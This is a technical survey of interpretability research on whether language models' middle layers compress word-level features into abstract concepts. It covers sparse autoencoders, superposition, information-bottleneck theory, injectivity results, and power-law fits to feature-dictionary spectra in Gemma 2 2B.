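# Do the middle layers of language models compress word-level features into abstract concepts?

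## Layers, features and the meanings of compression

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and produces a probability for each possible next piece. Training, rather than a designer, sets the numbers inside the layers, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent. This work is called interpretability.

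One hypothesis, called the bottleneck account here, is that a language model's first layers represent particular words, its middle layers compress these word-level representations into a smaller set of abstract concepts, and its last layers expand the concepts again to choose the next word. An abstract concept, in this sense, is a representation that stays the same when the wording, vocabulary or language changes but the meaning does not. The account began with *The Geometry of Concepts*, in which Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found an unusual shape at mid-depth in one small model and wrote that it "may hint that middle layers act as a bottleneck". They meant one kind of compression, but relevant research uses the word in at least four other senses, and measurements of the different kinds do not always rise and fall together.

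### One sentence on its way through a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Given the words "Alice and Bob cooked. Alice thanked", a competent model should continue with "Bob". This example is a simpler version of a test sentence used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. If each word and the full stop is one token, the sentence has seven. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, embeddings of 2,304 numbers each, and 26 layers, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). Before the first layer, the vector for "Bob" depends only on the token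 "Bob".

Each layer then makes two additions to each vector. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head (Gemma 2 2B has eight per layer) computes, for every position $i$, a set of weights $A_{ij}$ over the positions $j$ up to and including $i$. It multiplies each of those vectors by a matrix $W_V$, sums the results according to the weights, multiplies the sum by a second matrix $W_O$, and adds the outcome at position $i$. Leaving out some rescaling:

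$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

So if a head's weights at "thanked" fall mostly on "Bob", it copies something about Bob into the vector at "thanked". The second addition comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 2,304 numbers.

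*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the running total at a position, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Information added to the stream, such as the word "Bob", stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The paper reports hints that some neurons and heads do this by writing the negative of what is already there.

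After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at "thanked" into a score for each of the 256,128 tokens, and the scores become probabilities. Without the layers, the model could only guess from the current token, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers give a layer's relative depth, which is its position as a percentage of the total, so layer 13 of 26 is at 50%.

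### Features and superposition

A single number out of the 2,304 rarely corresponds to anything in particular, and in the residual stream there is little reason why it should. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and have a model with identical behaviour. So researchers look for directions instead. The working assumption is that a property of the input, such as "this is in French", has a direction of its own, and that an activation vector is a sum of such directions:

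$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

A feature is a direction $w_i$ in activation space that represents one property $i$ of the input, and $f_i$ is the strength of that property at this token.

Defining a single property is harder. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions. They leaned towards counting something as a property if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

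A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model can presumably use many more features than that. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is positive, only the first feature is on, and if it is negative, only the second is. The only ambiguous value is 0, which occurs when both features are on or both are off. If each feature is on 1% of the time, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. So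 when a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to test what it can recover from them, scores poorly, the information may still be there.

Small networks learn arrangements of this sort on their own during training. In their toy-model work, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were on most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were off 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Sparsity makes the overlap tolerable because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Higher dimensions have room for many more features, since the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues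 called it "very unclear" how far this carries over to large language models.

The residual stream has to carry a lot of information in relatively few dimensions. In their 2021 work on circuits, Elhage and colleagues estimated that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again. They called activations of this kind bottlenecks. In that sense, the stream is a bottleneck over much of its length, not only in the middle.

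### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody knows a trained model's feature directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, shallow network, estimates them from the model's activations. An ordinary autoencoder, used for compression, copies its input through a much narrower hidden layer, which forces it to summarize the input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that SAEs rely on a different intuition, that a body of text involves many concepts but any one piece of it involves few. An SAE's hidden layer can therefore be far wider than its input, as long as only a few of its units are active at a time.

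For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes a list of feature values $f$ and from these a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$ and the offsets $b_{enc}$ form the encoder, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets weak values to zero. $M$ is the size of the dictionary. The vector $d_i$ is the dictionary vector of feature $i$, the direction that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when that feature is active, and $b_{dec}$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

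$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes use of the dictionary. $S(f)$ measures how much of the dictionary this activation needed, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues defined $S(f)$ as the sum of the absolute values of the $f_i$, the L1 norm. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used the number of nonzero features, the L0 norm. With either definition, a larger $\lambda$ gives a less accurate reconstruction from fewer features.

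*Gemma Scope* is a public collection of more than 400 such SAEs, with at least one for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Its dictionaries contain from about 16,000 to about a million vectors, while the 2B model has 2,304 dimensions. Every dictionary vector has length 1, so the dictionary shows directions but not how much the model uses them. The team also excluded the marker that opens each text from the training data. This matters because in many models the first position holds far larger values than any other position.

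Researchers label a feature by looking at the tokens on which its value is highest. In Pythia, a family of small open models, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature very close to the surface of the text. It responded mainly to apostrophes, and when they removed it from the residual stream, the score for "s" as the next token dropped most.

Good scores for interpretability and for editing a model's behaviour are weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary contains the model's own units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs with directions or activation patterns fixed at random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.72. Researchers also dispute whether SAE features are atomic, meaning that they have no simpler parts. Li and colleagues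 call the SAE basis the model's "atomic concept space", yet they also cite work in which SAE features turned out to be combinations of simpler ones. Any count of features is therefore relative to a dictionary, and a different dictionary may well give a different number.

### Variance and its directions

Several of the measurements start from a cloud of vectors and ask in which directions it spreads. Four points in a plane are enough to show how this works: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 0). The variance of the first coordinate, its average squared distance from the mean, is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the second coordinate has the same. The covariance, the average product of the two coordinates, is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. Together these make the covariance matrix:

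$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The points lie mostly along one diagonal. The eigenvalues of $C$ show this, while the two fives alone would suggest an even spread. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Multiplying $C$ by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. These are the variances along the two diagonals, so 90% of the total variance lies along the first.

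A cloud in 2,304 dimensions has 2,304 eigenvalues, and the list of them from largest to smallest is its covariance spectrum. A flat spectrum belongs to a round cloud, a steep one to a cloud shaped more like a cigar. One way to reduce the list to a single number is to turn the eigenvalues into shares $q_k$ of the total and compute

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\right)$$

This measure is the exponential of an entropy, and it gives an effective number of directions. In the plane, equal shares give 2, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

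### Five quantities under one name

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions at every layer. It lacks the bottleneck that forces an ordinary autoencoder to compress, so any compression must lie in how the vectors use those dimensions. The related term "capacity" is also ambiguous, and Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities with that name.

Suppose first that the vectors come from the tokens of a single prompt. The sentence about Alice and Bob gives seven vectors at each layer. If nearly all their variance lies along one or two directions, their matrix-based entropy, which is computed from their singular values, is low. This entropy measures the spread of tokens within one text, not how that text differs from others.

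Researchers can instead pool vectors from thousands of prompts, often one per prompt, and estimate the intrinsic dimension of the resulting cloud of points, which is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe it locally. A wire coiled through a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the wire fixes any point on it, even though its variance is spread across three directions. Nearly all the variance of a thin slab lies in two directions, but locating a point inside it still takes three coordinates, so its intrinsic dimension is three.

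Compression can also mean a loss of information in the strict sense. The mutual information between the input and a layer's vectors is the number of bits by which the vectors reduce uncertainty about the input. If two wordings give identical vectors at every position, every later layer will also produce identical vectors for them. This would be the most literal way for a model to discard surface detail. A limited number of dimensions does not force such a loss. Shi and colleagues give a bound by which $m$ coordinates that range from $-R$ to $R$ with a resolution of $\delta$ can distinguish up to $(1 + 2R/\delta)^m$ messages. If each of Gemma's 2,304 coordinates had only three distinguishable values, the vector could still hold about 3,650 bits, enough to list about 200 random tokens from the vocabulary at 18 bits each. A model may not use its vectors this way, but a claim that it has lost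 information requires a measurement of information, not just of the shape of the cloud of vectors.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. They run an SAE over many samples, calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation, and put these shares through the formula used above for the effective number of directions. The result, $F$, might be 50 for a layer with a thousand features, most of which fire rarely. In the six-layer Pythia-70M, $F$ rises early, falls through the middle layers, rises again and drops at the end. This roughly fits the bottleneck account, but they call the analysis exploratory, and for one MLP layer the text gives 5,600 effective features while a figure caption gives 10,000. They also use "compression" in the opposite sense to the bottleneck account, because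 they say a layer compresses more when it packs more effective features into its neurons. In this sense, compression in Pythia-70M peaks in the early layers, where effective features are most numerous.

Finally, Li and colleagues computed the covariance spectrum of the dictionary vectors that an SAE learned from activations. A steep spectrum here means that the vectors are concentrated in a few directions. The calculation uses only these vectors and not the activations, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires in every line.

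A small invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and four features, which point right, left, up and down. Out of twenty tokens, nine activate "right" with strength 1, nine activate "left" with strength 1, one activates "up" with strength 3 and one activates "down" with strength 3. The variance is 18/20 = 0.9 along each axis. The next layer only triples the two vertical vectors, from 3 to 9, which raises the vertical variance to 162/20 = 8.1.

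| Quantity | First layer | Next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of token variance in the widest direction | 50% | 90% |
| Effective number of directions | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Effective number of features | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Bits about which of the four kinds a token is | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of dictionary variance in the widest direction | 50% | 50% |

The feature count rises because the four features' total activations, which were 9, 9, 3 and 3 at first, have become equal. Twenty tokens are too few to estimate intrinsic dimension, but stretching a cloud of points along one axis does not change the number of coordinates needed to describe it. The second layer is therefore strongly compressed when measured by the spectrum of its tokens, but slightly expanded when measured by the features in use. The only change was that two of the twenty token vectors got longer, which did not make any token more abstract.

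## Theories of what the middle layers do

The idea that neural networks learn by compressing their input is older than research on the middle layers of language models. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general rule for what a summary should keep, and Tishby and Zaslavsky applied it to neural networks in 2015. Researchers long disputed how to measure compression in these networks, but the theory still implies limits on what a middle layer can do.

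### The information bottleneck

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the thing to predict, and $T$ a summary that depends only on $X$. The best summary, according to the theory, is the one that minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, in bits, between two variables, and $\beta$ sets how much the prediction is worth.

Suppose a model receives one of four equally likely prompts, "big dog", "large dog", "big cat" or "large cat", and has to predict whether the next word is "barked" or "purred". Identifying the prompt takes two bits of information, but predicting the next word takes one, because the next word depends only on the animal.

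| What the summary keeps | $I(X;T)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | Objective at $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The animal | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The adjective | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best summary keeps the animal and drops the adjective. It is identical for "big dog" and "large dog", so it is a simple example of an abstract concept. If $\beta$ is below 1, however, prediction has too little weight and the best summary is empty. Which details count as surface details also depends on $Y$. If the model later had to repeat the prompt word for word, the adjective would be as relevant as the animal.

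In a neural network, each layer can play the part of $T$. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated all the activations of a layer as a single variable $T_i$. Each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, so information about the input can never rise with depth:

$$H(X) \ge I(X;T_1) \ge I(X;T_2) \ge \dots$$

The data processing inequality implies that no later layer can recover information about the input that a middle layer as a whole has lost. This excludes the reading of the bottleneck account in which the middle layers lose some of that information and later layers restore it. A model that compresses and then expands must therefore be compressing something other than its total information about the input.

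Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the theory on small networks with up to seven layers, whose widths narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each network took one of 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits as input and produced a yes or no as output. Each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each unit's activation into 30 equal bins and counted how often inputs, labels and bins occurred together.

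Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this compression largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting, in which a network learns the training examples but not a rule that works on new ones. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples.

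Both phases occur during training, whereas the bottleneck account concerns depth in a trained model. The networks studied also became narrower at each layer, while the residual stream keeps the same width. Even if the result had held for all networks of this kind, it would have supported the bottleneck account only by analogy.

### The objection to the measurement

The compression phase did not appear in every network. Saxe et al. (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared and information about the input rose throughout training.

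They explained the difference with a network that has a single hidden unit. Its input $x$ is a random number from a bell curve, the unit computes $\tanh(wx)$, and the experimenter sorts the output into 30 bins. When the weight $w$ is close to zero, every output is close to zero, so the bin gives little information about $x$. As $w$ grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. Once $w$ is very large, nearly every output lands in one of the two end bins, near −1 or 1. The bin then shows only whether $x$ was positive, which is about one bit. Training starts with small weights that grow, so the measured information rises and then falls. A ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights keep spreading its positive outputs over more bins.

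For a continuous input, the true mutual information is infinite, because an exact value of $\tanh(wx)$ determines $x$, however large $w$ is. Binning makes the measurement finite, but the result depends on the bins, which are not part of the network. In the journal version of the paper, Saxe et al. (2019) attribute the original findings to the assumptions that make the measurement finite. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen part of the problem, pointing out that mutual information does not change under any invertible transformation, and proposed adding a little noise to fix it. Saxe et al. replied that the networks contain no such noise in training or in use.

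They also found that compression did not always accompany good performance on new data. Networks with tanh units that trained on only 30% of the data compressed while overfitting, and some linear networks did well on new data without compressing. Compression also appeared when every update used the whole training set, so it did not require randomness in the updates.

One experiment in "On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" gives the bottleneck account some support. It used a linear network with 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the right answer. With a fixed amount of noise assumed for the measurement, the network's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs first grew and then fell, while its information about the input as a whole kept rising. A network can therefore suppress irrelevant detail without losing information overall. In a language model, information about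 wording and information about meaning have to be measured separately.

### What changes with the training objective

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, did something similar, but compared layers instead of stages of training. They trained the same six-layer transformer architecture for three tasks. One model predicted the next token, as GPT-style models do. Another was a masked language model, which learns to fill in tokens that the experimenters have hidden or replaced, using the text on both sides. The third was the encoder of a translation system, which processes the source sentence.

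Voita and colleagues gathered vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters at each layer, and calculated how much information a vector's cluster gave about the token at that position. They used clusters because binning each of the 512 numbers in a vector was infeasible.

In the next-token model, information about the current token fell steadily with depth, while information about the next one rose. Current-token information fell much less in the translation model, presumably because translation depends on the exact word. In the masked model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. This recovery is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies to a whole layer, because attention can bring information back to one position from the others. Estimates of mutual information are unreliable in so many dimensions,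 so the team also measured how often a vector's nearest neighbours came from the same word, and found very similar curves.

The bottleneck account says that models lose and then recover token identity, but this pattern appeared in the masked model and not in the next-token model. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) report nearly the reverse for matrix-based entropy. Its fall and later rise across depth, called the compression valley, is pronounced in next-token models and mild in masked ones. The models differ in size and age, so the comparison is not clean. Still, the valley seems unlikely to be a direct sign of a model losing and recovering token identity, because the kind of model that does this most clearly has the weaker valley.

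Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) adapted the information bottleneck to large models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They followed OLMo2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, through its training and found an expansion followed by slow compression towards the theoretical optimum. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did not compress well late in training. To get these estimates, they scaled every vector to length 1, compared it with a set of random directions, and turned the similarities into soft assignments, which spread each vector across several bins instead of placing it in one.

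This does not answer the question for the middle layers, because the main estimate is an average over all layers. Most of the results also take $X$ to be the identity of a single token, not the whole prompt. A fall in this number therefore means that a token's direction, at a certain level of blur, reveals less about which token it is, but does not necessarily mean that the model has lost information about the text.

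A further difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no fixed $Y$. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model must be ready for follow-up questions, and that the residual stream tends to inhibit compression because information in it persists by default. They showed models that handle both images and text a picture of several objects and asked, for example, whether it contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream could recover almost everything else in the scene, including the colours of objects in the background. This shows that a model can carry plenty of information irrelevant to its one-word answer, but not that the middle layers keep all of it, because the researchers took the best layer for each property.

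Researchers can build a bottleneck into a transformer. Behjati, Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained a six-layer encoder that read text one character at a time. In its last three layers, they added noise and a penalty that encouraged the model to drop whole vectors. The first two of these layers kept about 99% of their vectors, and the last kept about 35%. The groups of characters that formed there often matched words, scoring 79 out of 100 compared with 65 for an ordinary transformer. The model was also somewhat better at recognizing the topic of scientific texts, scoring 48 compared with 45. So compression of this kind can produce abstraction, but an ordinary language model has neither the noise nor the penalty, and it keeps one vector per token through every layer.

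### How a layer can keep everything and still hide the wording

There is a strong argument that the middle layers of an ordinary decoder-only transformer lose no information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, the map from prompts to last-token vectors is injective, meaning that two different prompts never give exactly the same vector.

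The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. The operations in a transformer are all real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors is therefore enough to show that collisions, where the vectors are identical, are exceptional. If the prompts differ at an earlier position, for instance, an attention head at the last token can put almost all its weight on that position and copy the information there. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume, so the untrained model is injective, meaning that different prompts produce different vectors.

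Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the possibility that training pushes the weights onto the exceptional set. They show that a step of gradient descent is a smooth map that is locally reversible almost everywhere. The step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten the region into a set with no volume, such as the exceptional set.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, smooth activation functions and training steps of ordinary size, and it fails if two tokens have identical embeddings. Real models run at limited precision, so the team also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 in the last (a separate test gives 1.274 for the last). The middle layer therefore shows no sign of a collapse, although raw distances also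 increase if the vectors merely get longer.

They also reconstructed prompts from the activations. Their algorithm, SipIt, needs the vectors at every position in one layer. It works from left to right, because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. For each position, it runs the model on the tokens recovered so far plus a candidate for the next one, and keeps the candidate whose vector matches the given one. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked, but took over an hour.

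The prompt can be recovered only because it is made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) stresses that a transformer is not invertible for arbitrary input vectors, since several of its parts can map different vectors to the same result.

In terms of the information bottleneck, the consequence is drastic. If a layer's vectors identify the prompt exactly, no uncertainty about the prompt is left, so for every layer

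$$I(X;T_i) = H(X), \qquad I(T_i;Y) = I(X;Y)$$

Neither number changes with depth, so the bottleneck objective is the same for every layer and gives no reason to treat the middle layers differently. If "discarding surface detail" means losing information about the prompt, the middle layers do not discard it, and the strict version of the bottleneck account is wrong.

A weaker version survives, in which the wording is still there but harder to read. Take the four prompts about dogs and cats again. Let $a$ be 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and let $w$ be 1 for "big" and −1 for "large". Here are three layers that could represent them:

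| Layer's vector | Information | Linear probe for the adjective | After rounding to the nearest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,\; w)$ | 2 bits | Perfect | 2 bits |
| $(a,\; w/1000)$ | 2 bits | Perfect in principle, useless with slight noise | 1 bit |
| $(a,\; a \times w)$ | 2 bits | At most three of the four prompts right | 2 bits |

All three layers are injective. With $(a, w/1000)$, the adjective's value is too small to detect at limited precision. With $(a, a \times w)$, the second coordinate is as large as before but depends on both the adjective and the animal. "Big" is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "large" is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no straight line separates the two adjectives. A small nonlinear network could still recover the adjective by multiplying the two coordinates. The binning method would miss the adjective only with $(a, w/1000)$, and a high-precision linear probe would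 miss it only with $(a, a \times w)$.

Later layers can use only the information they can extract from a middle layer's output. SipIt can rerun the model on one candidate token after another, but each layer has only a single pass of attention and an MLP, so it can make little use of a detail that only a search could recover. A middle layer could therefore make wording nearly inaccessible to later layers while leaving meaning easy to use, and the theorem would still be true.

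Nikolaou and colleagues did not test for this, though some of their results bear on it. In the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the closest pairs of prompts were mostly pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end. Shrinking surface differences could explain this, but so could the fact that such prompts are nearly identical to begin with. They also wrote translation exercises that had the same answer and differed only in the separator, such as an arrow or a colon. The smallest distance between the vectors at these separators rose from 0.69 in Llama's first layer to 1.63 in the middle and 4.20 at the end, so this surface difference did not shrink, at least in absolute terms. Neither result includes a comparison with differences in meaning, so neither can show whether surface features or meaning became easier to read.

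### Five accounts of the middle layers

Supporters of the bottleneck account cite the quality of mid-depth representations. Skean and colleagues used each layer's output as a summary of a text and scored the summaries on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. A layer near the middle was often the best, and the average gain over the last layer ranged from 2% to 16%. They attribute this to a balance between keeping useful features and discarding noise, and say the mid-layer bottleneck appears "crucial" to that balance. Li and colleagues were more tentative about the shape they found in their dictionary. Given injectivity, both proposals make most sense as claims about how easily later layers can extract wording and meaning.

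Cheng and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view of the geometry. They argue that a model forms its first full abstraction of the input in a phase where its representations occupy many dimensions. The intuition is that the meaning of a sentence depends on many things at once, including who did what, in what order and in what tone, so a vector that combines them needs more independent coordinates than one that represents a single word. Both views place abstraction somewhere around the middle layers, but they differ on whether it requires fewer dimensions or more.

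Another theory is that the compression valley is a side effect of massive activations, the extremely large values that many models have at the first position. These values put nearly all the variance along one direction, which provably makes matrix-based entropy low, whatever the other vectors contain. If this is right, the valley is real but provides little evidence about whether the middle layers form abstract concepts.

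A fourth group of researchers sees the layers as a sequence of steps. Lad and colleagues argue that a model passes through distinct stages, from assembling tokens into words to sharpening its final prediction. Others in this group think every layer makes a small improvement to a running guess. The logit lens shows these guesses by applying the unembedding to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. Fedzechkina and colleagues summarize this work as showing that the predictions start out diffuse and become sharp towards the end.

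Two further results fit the idea of steady change. Voita and colleagues found that their next-token model gradually lost information about the past and gained information about the future. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, across 262,144 sentences, the vectors at a given position have higher entropy in deeper layers, and interprets the rise as each layer adding more context. But this entropy measures variety across texts, so it could rise even while the vectors within one text became more similar.

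In the last account, the middle layers represent concepts in a space shared by different languages and wordings, whatever the geometry of that space. The early layers would translate a particular language into this space, and the late layers would translate back out of it. A question in French and the same question in English would then have similar vectors in the middle layers and different ones in the first and last layers.

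### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about the evidence in the rest of the report. Some entries are inferred from an account's logic rather than taken from a published statement by its supporters.

| Evidence | Bottleneck | High-dimensional phase | Massive activations | Stages or refinement | Shared concept space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of dictionary vectors | Steepest in the middle | Flatter where abstraction begins | No effect if SAE training leaves out the first position | Slow drift, or jumps between stages | No clear prediction |
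| Features followed from layer to layer | Token features merge into fewer concepts, which later split | Features combine into a richer set | No prediction | Most features persist, or many change at a stage boundary | Features for one concept in several languages merge, then separate |
| Matrix-based entropy within a prompt | Falls even without the massive activation | No clear prediction | Falls only with the massive activation | No fixed shape | No clear prediction |
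| Intrinsic dimension across prompts | Lowest in the middle | Peaks where abstraction begins | No prediction | Gradual change, or turns between stages | Could be high or low |
| Probes | Meaning gets easier to read and wording harder | Meaning is easy to read from the peak onwards, and wording need not fade | Scores do not follow the valley | Words, grammar, meaning and the next token peak in turn | A probe trained in one language works in another |
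| Paraphrases and translations | Move together as wording fades | Move together from the peak onwards | No prediction | Move together in one stage and apart near the output | Are closest in the middle |
| Interventions | Preventing compression harms abstraction | Removing dimensions at the peak harms abstraction | Removing the massive activation removes the valley but spares the concepts | Skipping or swapping neighbouring middle layers does little harm | Moving a concept between languages changes the answer but not its language |

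Several of these accounts can be true at once. The massive-activation account explains one number calculated within a single prompt, so it is compatible with any view of how concepts form. It can hold in the same layer as a high-dimensional phase, because the vectors of different prompts may spread out while one very large vector dominates each prompt. A shared concept space could have few or many dimensions, and it could be one of the stages a model passes through. Gradual refinement fits less well with the bottleneck account, because gradual refinement gives no reason to expect a distinct change halfway through the model.

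The evidence could weaken the bottleneck account more than the other theories. If intrinsic dimension across prompts peaks where meaning becomes easy to read, the high-dimensional account describes that part of the geometry better. If the compression valley vanishes along with the massive activation, entropy is no longer evidence for a compact code. The dictionary spectrum might still be evidence for one, but finding compression and abstraction at the same depth would not show that one produces the other, because something else could cause both. An experiment would have to change the compression and test whether the abstraction changes with it.

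## The shape of the feature dictionary at each layer

Li and colleagues measured the spectrum of dictionary vectors to learn whether an SAE's features form patterns in space, not to look for compression. They studied three scales, named after atoms, brains and galaxies. The hint of a bottleneck came from the galaxy scale, the largest, but the two smaller scales help to interpret it.

At the atomic scale, Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms of meaning. If the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", the four words' vectors form a parallelogram. They first found mostly noise, partly because the main direction among the differences between words in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B reflected word length. This distorted comparisons such as Austria and Vienna with Switzerland and Bern. When they removed such irrelevant directions from the model's activations, the parallelograms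 became much clearer. Word pairs were easier to group by their relation in the middle layers. This is a small sign of abstraction there, and it does not depend on any dictionary.

For the brain scale, they ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features of a layer-12 SAE fired within the same 256 tokens. Features that fired together also tended to point in similar directions. One group of features that fired together was most active on code and mathematics. A classifier predicted a feature's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions. The link between firing together and pointing in similar directions was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12.

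### Fitting a power law

For each layer, Li and colleagues' galaxy-scale analysis took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features and treated its dictionary vectors as a cloud of points in 2,304 dimensions. The smallest eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix dropped abruptly, which they attributed to the limited number of points. They therefore kept only the first 100 principal components, the directions with the most variance.

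The eigenvalues roughly followed a power law, in which the $k$-th eigenvalue depends on its rank $k$ like this:

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}, \qquad \ln \lambda_k = c - \alpha \ln k$$

On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, and a slope of 0 means that all directions have equal variance. Linear regression gave a slope of −0.24 at layer 0 (the first of 26), −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24.

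Even random vectors do not give a perfectly flat spectrum, because any finite sample varies slightly more in some directions than in others. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from random matrix theory, predicts the size of this effect. For 16,384 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the square root of the ratio of dimensions to vectors is 0.375, so the largest eigenvalue should be about $(1 + 0.375)^2 \approx 1.89$ times the average. The hundredth should be about 1.70 times the average, and a line through the first hundred has a slope of about −0.03. All three measured slopes are much steeper, so the dictionaries are clearly not sets of random vectors.

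To see what the slopes mean, suppose the eigenvalues follow the fitted line exactly. If the first eigenvalue at layer 12 is 1, the tenth is $10^{-0.47} \approx 0.34$ and the hundredth is 0.11. The first ten add up to 5.2 and all hundred to 20.4, so the first ten account for 26% of the variance. At layer 0, the sums are 7.1 and 42.9, so the first ten account for 16%.

| | Slope | First eigenvalue ÷ hundredth | Share of the first 10 | Effective number of directions |
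|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equal | 0 | 1.0 | 10% | 100 |
| Layer 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 | 16% | 97 |
| Layer 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 | 26% | 86 |
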